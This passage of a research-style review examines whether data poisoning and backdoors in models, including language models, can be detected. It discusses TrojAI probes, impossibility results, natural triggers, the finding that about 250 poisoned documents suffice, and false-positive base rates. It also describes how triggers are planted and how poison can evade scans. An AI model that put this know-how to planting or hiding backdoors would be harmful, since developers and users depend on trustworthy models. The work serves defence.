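- Poison that changes a model's behaviour also changes its internals.
- That change differs from the variation that ordinary data produce.
- The defender knows where to look for it.
- The scan makes few enough errors for her to act on its results.

There is good evidence that poison changes a model's internals. The other three premises usually hold only if the defender knows something beyond the dataset or model she is scanning.

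### Whether poison changes the internals

A model that has learned to react to "pls" must, almost by definition, differ somewhere in its weights from a model of the same design that hasn't, because two models with the same design and identical weights behave identically. In practice, the difference is useful only if a defender can interpret it.

With enough labelled examples, a defender can usually tell poison apart from ordinary data. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a test on 40 language models with fixed triggers. At every layer, researchers took the average representation of inputs that set off the planted response, subtracted the average for inputs that didn't, and used the difference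 as a probe. The best layer's AUC averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. The result was the same when the clean inputs ended in the last word of the trigger, so the probes weren't just recognising that word. Most probes stopped improving after about the fourth of 32 layers, which fits the finding on the Gaperon models that a trigger's representation forms early.

Backdoors were easier to detect when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in the training text. The average AUC was 0.998 for these backdoors and 0.865 for those whose response could come anywhere later in the text.

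The same programme compared a clean version of Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, with two poisoned versions, one with the trigger "thick" and the other with the trigger "seriously". Each trigger received more attention in the model poisoned with it than in the other two models, so the effect doesn't come from the word alone. However, the comparison used only five prompts for each trigger.

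A change that is clear on triggered inputs can still be hard to find in the weights. Reese and colleagues report that detectors based on weight statistics worked best on smaller models and with a reference set for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too small to stand out. A clean reference model helps because the defender can subtract its weights from the suspect model's.

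Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, rank detectors by the information they receive and point out that a detector with the training data can always do at least as well as one with only the trained model. This is because anyone with the data can train the model. Training therefore doesn't create new evidence of poison, but it can make the evidence much easier to find, as it did for activation clustering on handwritten digits.

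### Whether a trigger differs from an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger need not differ from an ordinary feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat works as a trigger, but a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label.

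An attacker may not have to change the training data. An ordinary ImageNet classifier tends to output "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to a picture of another object. Deer antlers have a similar effect in models trained on CIFAR-10.

Now imagine two identical datasets with many cats in hats. In one, an attacker added the hats. In the other, cat owners simply liked taking such photographs. A scan that sees only the data and the model must give both datasets the same scores, so it can't be right about both. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to make assumptions about the clean data or the attack, and they identify several:

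- Clean and poisoned examples form separate groups among the activations. Spectral signatures and activation clustering rely on this.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch. A hat needn't fit that description.
- Poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data. Clean-label poison can violate this.
- The features a model needs occur in more examples than the attacker can poison. This allows a mathematical guarantee, but it seems unrealistic because many useful features are rare.

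An attacker who knows that a defender is relying on separate groups can defeat the scan.

Pichler and colleagues prove a more general result about detectors that are given the training set and a perfect description of the clean data. If the number of possible examples is unlimited, every such detector does no better than a coin toss on some combination of clean data and attack. Real data have a limit, but it is usually enormous. To keep its error rate at 10% against every possible attack, a detector would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is only about ten examples.

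An example shows why the bound is so large. Suppose every possible image is equally likely in the clean data, and the attacker draws his images from a secret set containing one in a thousand of them. Any single poisoned image could also have come from the clean data. The only sign of the attack is that the poisoned images start to repeat sooner, because they come from a smaller set, and no real dataset is big enough for repeats to appear. More trusted examples wouldn't help, because the detector already has the exact distribution of the clean data.

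The theorem rules out a scan that works without any assumptions about the attacker, but Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios. The result is also less discouraging in practice because photographs aren't uniformly random images, and the proof counts any sufficiently different data as an attack, whether or not training on them plants a working backdoor.

A trusted set can help once the defender makes such an assumption. In the cat example, she might assume that cats wear hats about as often in her trusted photographs as in the rest of the data. If 1 in 1,000 cats wears a hat in the trusted photographs but 1 in 20 does in the suspect ones, she has a reason to investigate. She would also see from the trusted set that ordinary data contain tennis balls. But the trusted set has to resemble the suspect data, and she has to think of counting hats or use a scan that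 counts them for her.

Data provenance, a record of where each example came from, gives more direct evidence of whether somebody planted the hat examples. If most of them came from one account that joined last month, that would suggest somebody planted them, and the model's activations could not show where they came from.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report poison that survived 11 defences applied to the data. They say that a defender can't filter it out even if she knows exactly how the attacker placed it, and they recommend adding audits after training and methods that examine the model's internals.

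### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues offer their own assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature as anything an input either has or lacks, such as a hat or a red square. Let g(k) be the average output of models trained on random parts of the data that include exactly k examples with the feature. They measure this output on other examples with the feature, as the margin by which the model favours the label in the training data. The strength of the feature is then

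s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

This is the effect of adding one more example. Suppose the average margin on images with a red square is 2.00 when 100 such images are in the training set and 2.03 when there are 101. The strength at 100 is then 0.03. For grass, the margin might rise by only 0.001, because the model doesn't depend on grass to predict the label. (These numbers are invented.)

If p training examples contain the trigger, and each model trains on a share α of the data, the assumption is

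s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

for some positive δ and every other feature that exactly p examples contain. The argument for it is that a model trained without poison shouldn't respond to the trigger, so g(0) is small, while a successful attack makes g(p) large. The curve must therefore rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. But the method measures its slope near αp, where it may be flat.

The defender can't calculate the strength of the trigger directly, since she doesn't know what it is. The method instead looks for a group of examples that reinforce one another:

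1. Train many models on random subsets of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 in each experiment, usually on half of CIFAR-10.
2. For each example, fit a linear formula that predicts the model's margin on it from which other examples were in the training set. They call this formula a datamodel. Its weights estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the margin.
3. Collect the weights in a table W with one row and one column per example.
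4. Find the group of p examples that raises its own members' margins the most, compared with what an average group of the same size would do.
5. Remove that group and retrain.

In symbols, if v has a 1 for each example in the group and a 0 for every other example, step 4 maximises

vᵀ(W − diag((p/n)·1ᵀW))v

where n is the size of the training set and 1 is a vector of ones. The first part adds up the effects that members of the group have on one another. The second subtracts the average effect of p examples chosen at random.

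The best group is guaranteed to be exactly the set of examples with the trigger if δ is greater than 2pC·ε^½·n^¼, where ε is the largest mean squared error of the datamodels and C is a certain constant. The trigger therefore needs a bigger lead over other features when the datamodels are less accurate or the dataset is larger.

In practice, nobody knows p, and finding the best group exactly takes too long, so the method uses an approximation that the guarantee doesn't cover. A greedy search starts from a random group and swaps examples in and out until no swap improves it. The search runs 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, and examples that often end up in the final group get higher scores.

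The defense worked well against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Undefended models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. Removing the examples with the highest scores, usually 10% of the data, and retraining raised that to between 83% and 85%, almost as high as without the trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Spectral signatures, another defense, left accuracy on triggered images below 32% in three of the attacks.

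However, an older method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better than the strongest-feature method in six of the eight attacks and reduced accuracy on clean data less. It assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data. But in an attack with correctly labelled poisoned examples, it reached only 71% on triggered images, compared with 85% for the strongest-feature method, so neither method's assumption is best for every attack.

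One of the eight experiments showed how the strongest-feature assumption can fail. At a 5% poisoning rate, half the dataset contained enough poison to teach the model the trigger fully, so adding another poisoned example made no difference and the trigger's strength was about zero. Leave-one-out scores fail on near-copies for the same reason. The estimated strengths separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUC of only 0.61, which rose to 0.99 when the researchers trained the models on 30% of the data instead of half.

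The researchers could see that something was wrong because they knew which examples were poisoned. Without that knowledge, a defender would have to try several subset sizes and decide which result to trust. Each size would also require 100,000 training runs, which is possible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

If an ordinary feature is stronger than the trigger, the method will flag that feature instead. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because the ordinary feature would make a more effective trigger. That is reasonable if the defender wants a model that is hard to manipulate, but a defender who wants to find an attacker might remove legitimate data by mistake, such as every photograph of a rare breed of dog.

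### Backdoors that nobody planted

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for natural backdoors in 56 downloaded models, most of them image classifiers. A natural backdoor is a fixed change to inputs that makes a normally trained model misclassify most of them, although a person would still recognise them correctly. The researchers found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65.

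Some models have natural backdoors, which are triggers that work even though nobody planted them. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model give 94% of 50,000 images a chosen wrong label. A planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the rating of 90% of the test reviews, probably because the review website Rotten Tomatoes had associated the word with one kind of review. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, though the model's design and how it was trained also matter.

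The evidence from TrojAI is more reassuring. Researchers looked for small patches that would make its traffic-sign classifiers give a wrong label, and found them in clean models as well as poisoned ones. Planted triggers almost always worked, but other patches of the same size and in the same position never worked more than 80% of the time, unless they had rediscovered a planted trigger. Many of these models had some training against adversarial inputs, which may be why their natural weak spots were less severe than those Tao and colleagues found.

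Clean models still caused false alarms. In nine of TrojAI's first 12 rounds of testing, at least half of the teams wrongly classified 4% to 14% of the clean models as poisoned. In the other three rounds, the figure was 1% to 3%. In some rounds, the misclassified models had unusually strong training against adversarial inputs. In one round, half of them had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used. Reese and colleagues don't claim that natural backdoors caused these errors, and an unfamiliar dataset could confuse a detector even if the model had no backdoor.

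Whether a natural backdoor counts as a false alarm depends on what the defender wants to know. Someone deciding whether to use a model should worry about both natural and planted backdoors. They may not need to know which kind they have found, since Tao and colleagues found that retraining could remove natural backdoors with less than a 2% loss of accuracy. But someone looking for poisoned examples could waste a lot of time investigating a natural trigger such as the word "tomatoes".

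A clean reference model can help distinguish poison from ordinary data. If the same trigger works in a model that someone else trained on similar data from a trusted source, the trigger probably arose from ordinary data. If it works only in the suspect model, poisoning is more likely, although two clean models can differ by chance.

### When no efficient test can tell

Natural features make backdoors hard to identify, and a malicious trainer can make them even harder to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly. For certain simple types of model, the researchers prove that no efficient test can distinguish the company's model from an honest one, even if the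 bank has its weights and all the training data. The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, much like those that encryption relies on.

A backdoor changes a model's internals, but finding that change can require an impractical amount of computation, so even a careful scan may miss the backdoor.

The result doesn't show that poisoning data can achieve the same thing. The attacker in the proof controls the training. He can use the prescribed data and algorithm, but he secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers that the algorithm uses. Someone who only adds documents to a dataset has no such control. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think poisoning would probably be detectable, and cite the success of spectral signatures. That success was on small image classifiers, so it is weak evidence about large language models.

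*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers an attacker whose method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending against this attacker is exactly as hard as learning the task. With limited computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible if the models are complex enough for their workings to be hidden. Large neural networks may well be that complex, but the paper gives no reason to think that ordinary training on poisoned data would hide a backdoor in this way.

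Knowing more about how the model was trained would help more than better scans would against a malicious trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking that the trainer ran the algorithm correctly and having the customer supply the random numbers it uses. A developer who trains her own model already controls both, so she can concentrate on the data.

### Whether the defender knows where to look

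The probes in the TrojAI test did well because the researchers had the triggers and could label which inputs set them off. Another test in the same programme, which had no labels, failed to find a backdoor. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on each of the 12 layers of a question-answering model with the trigger "playfully", using 16,384 features per layer, and did the same for a clean model. If an autoencoder had learned a feature for the backdoor, "playfully" should have changed the set of active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one.

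The poisoned model differed from the clean one at several layers. But the researchers found similar changes when they tested "talkative", a word with no planted effect, so they couldn't attribute the difference to the backdoor. They compared only one poisoned model with one clean one, and autoencoders trained with more knowledge of the planted behaviour might do better. Still, the result shows how easily a defender could mistake an ordinary difference between two models for a sign of poison.

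Searching the whole model also produces false alarms. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 activations at each token. A defender who tests each one separately and wrongly flags one in 1,000 would get about 131 false alarms per token from a clean model. Because a backdoor may not correspond to a single activation, she might also have to test combinations, which would produce many more.

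The ranking of detectors by Pichler and colleagues suggests that it would help a defender to know what the poisoned data look like. A perfect description of the clean data isn't enough to detect every attack, but if she has descriptions of both, detection becomes a standard statistical problem. For instance, if she knows that the poisoned examples contain "pls", she can search for it.

She will rarely know that much. She is more likely to start with a named behaviour, such as answering harmful requests. From that she can work out which outputs to test, which direction to measure and which training answers to examine, but not what the trigger is. ToxScreen's searches were given the behaviour and still depended on having the trigger among the candidates.

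A defender can also get labelled examples by planting her own backdoor, as in BDMMT, provided the attacker's backdoor works similarly. Reese and colleagues warn that detection methods often failed when teams moved them from one kind of model to another, such as from image models to text models, and took a lot of work to adapt. Examples from a backdoor planted in one kind of model may therefore not help a defender find backdoors in another.

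### How few poisoned documents are enough

The number of false alarms a defender can tolerate depends on how much poison there is to find. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as models and their training sets grow. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice as much. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and trained every combination three times, making 72 models in total.

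The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured it by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size tested, but 100 documents weren't enough to plant the behaviour.

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens (about 420,000 of 260 billion) and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The largest model learned the backdoor about as well as the smallest, although its share of poisoned data was more than 20 times smaller.

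The researchers found the same pattern in two other settings. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on text that taught it to switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well the attack worked.

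These results don't establish that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. The largest model the researchers trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and they tested only simple behaviours. More complex ones may need more poison. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, by an amount that depended on how the poison had been distributed.

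### Whether the errors are few enough

Suppose an attacker hides 250 poisoned documents among 10 million, and a scan catches every one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100,000 clean documents. Only 250 of the roughly 100,250 flagged documents, or 0.25%, are poisoned. The table shows how this share changes as the false-positive rate falls.

| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
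|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 20% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 71% |

When poison is very rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. This base-rate problem gets worse as training sets grow if the number of documents an attacker needs stays the same. If an attacker still needs only 250 documents in a dataset of 100 million, a scan with a false-positive rate of 0.01% flags 10,000 clean documents, and only 2.4% of its flags are correct.

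Some methods have come close to these error rates. Confusion training wrongly flagged 0.1% of ImageNet, and FIT removed 0.02% of the clean film reviews in its test. At 0.02%, about 11% of flags in the 10-million-document example would be correct. But both tests had much more poison than that example, and neither involved the pretraining data of a large language model. Many other studies give defenders even less information. Pichler and colleagues observe that most of them test detectors only on backdoored models and don't report how often the detectors wrongly flag clean ones.

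How much these errors matter depends on what the defender does with the flagged documents. If she has people read each one for a minute, 100,000 documents take about 1,670 hours. If she deletes them, she loses 1% of her data, which may hardly affect the model. Automatic deletion can therefore work at a false-positive rate that would make human review impractical. But if the false alarms all concerned one subject, such as medicine, the model could lose much of what it knows about that subject.

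When a defender deletes flagged documents automatically, the share of poison the scan misses matters more. If an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents to get past the scan, he has to plant 2,500 when it catches 90% of them and 25,000 when it catches 99%. These figures assume that he can't predict which documents the scan will miss. If he can, he may need to plant only 250 of that kind.

Flagging only the documents that two scans both flag can reduce false alarms. If each scan wrongly flags 1% of clean documents and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01% of them. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from a single team. But the grocery-review models that confused several teams suggest that detectors' errors aren't fully independent, so the real gain is probably smaller.

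Checking data provenance can help as much as using a far better scan. If the defender can trace 9.9 million of her documents to sources that an attacker couldn't have changed, she needs to scan only the other 100,000. A false-positive rate of 1% then produces about 1,000 false alarms, and 20% of the flags are correct, the same as if she had scanned the whole dataset with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks as one of several safeguards, since they think no single safeguard is enough. They also say it is impractical for any one organisation to fully vet the outside data and models it uses. If the attacker has compromised a source the defender trusts, her scan will skip the documents he poisoned there.

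A developer can use a trusted set of documents to check a scan's false-positive rate before relying on it, but measuring a very low rate takes many documents. If the scan flags none of 1,000 trusted documents, its true rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 false alarms among 10 million clean documents. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, the developer would need the scan to flag none of about 30,000 trusted documents. Those documents would also have to resemble the data to be scanned, because a scan that works well on encyclopedia articles might flag a large share of ordinary forum posts.
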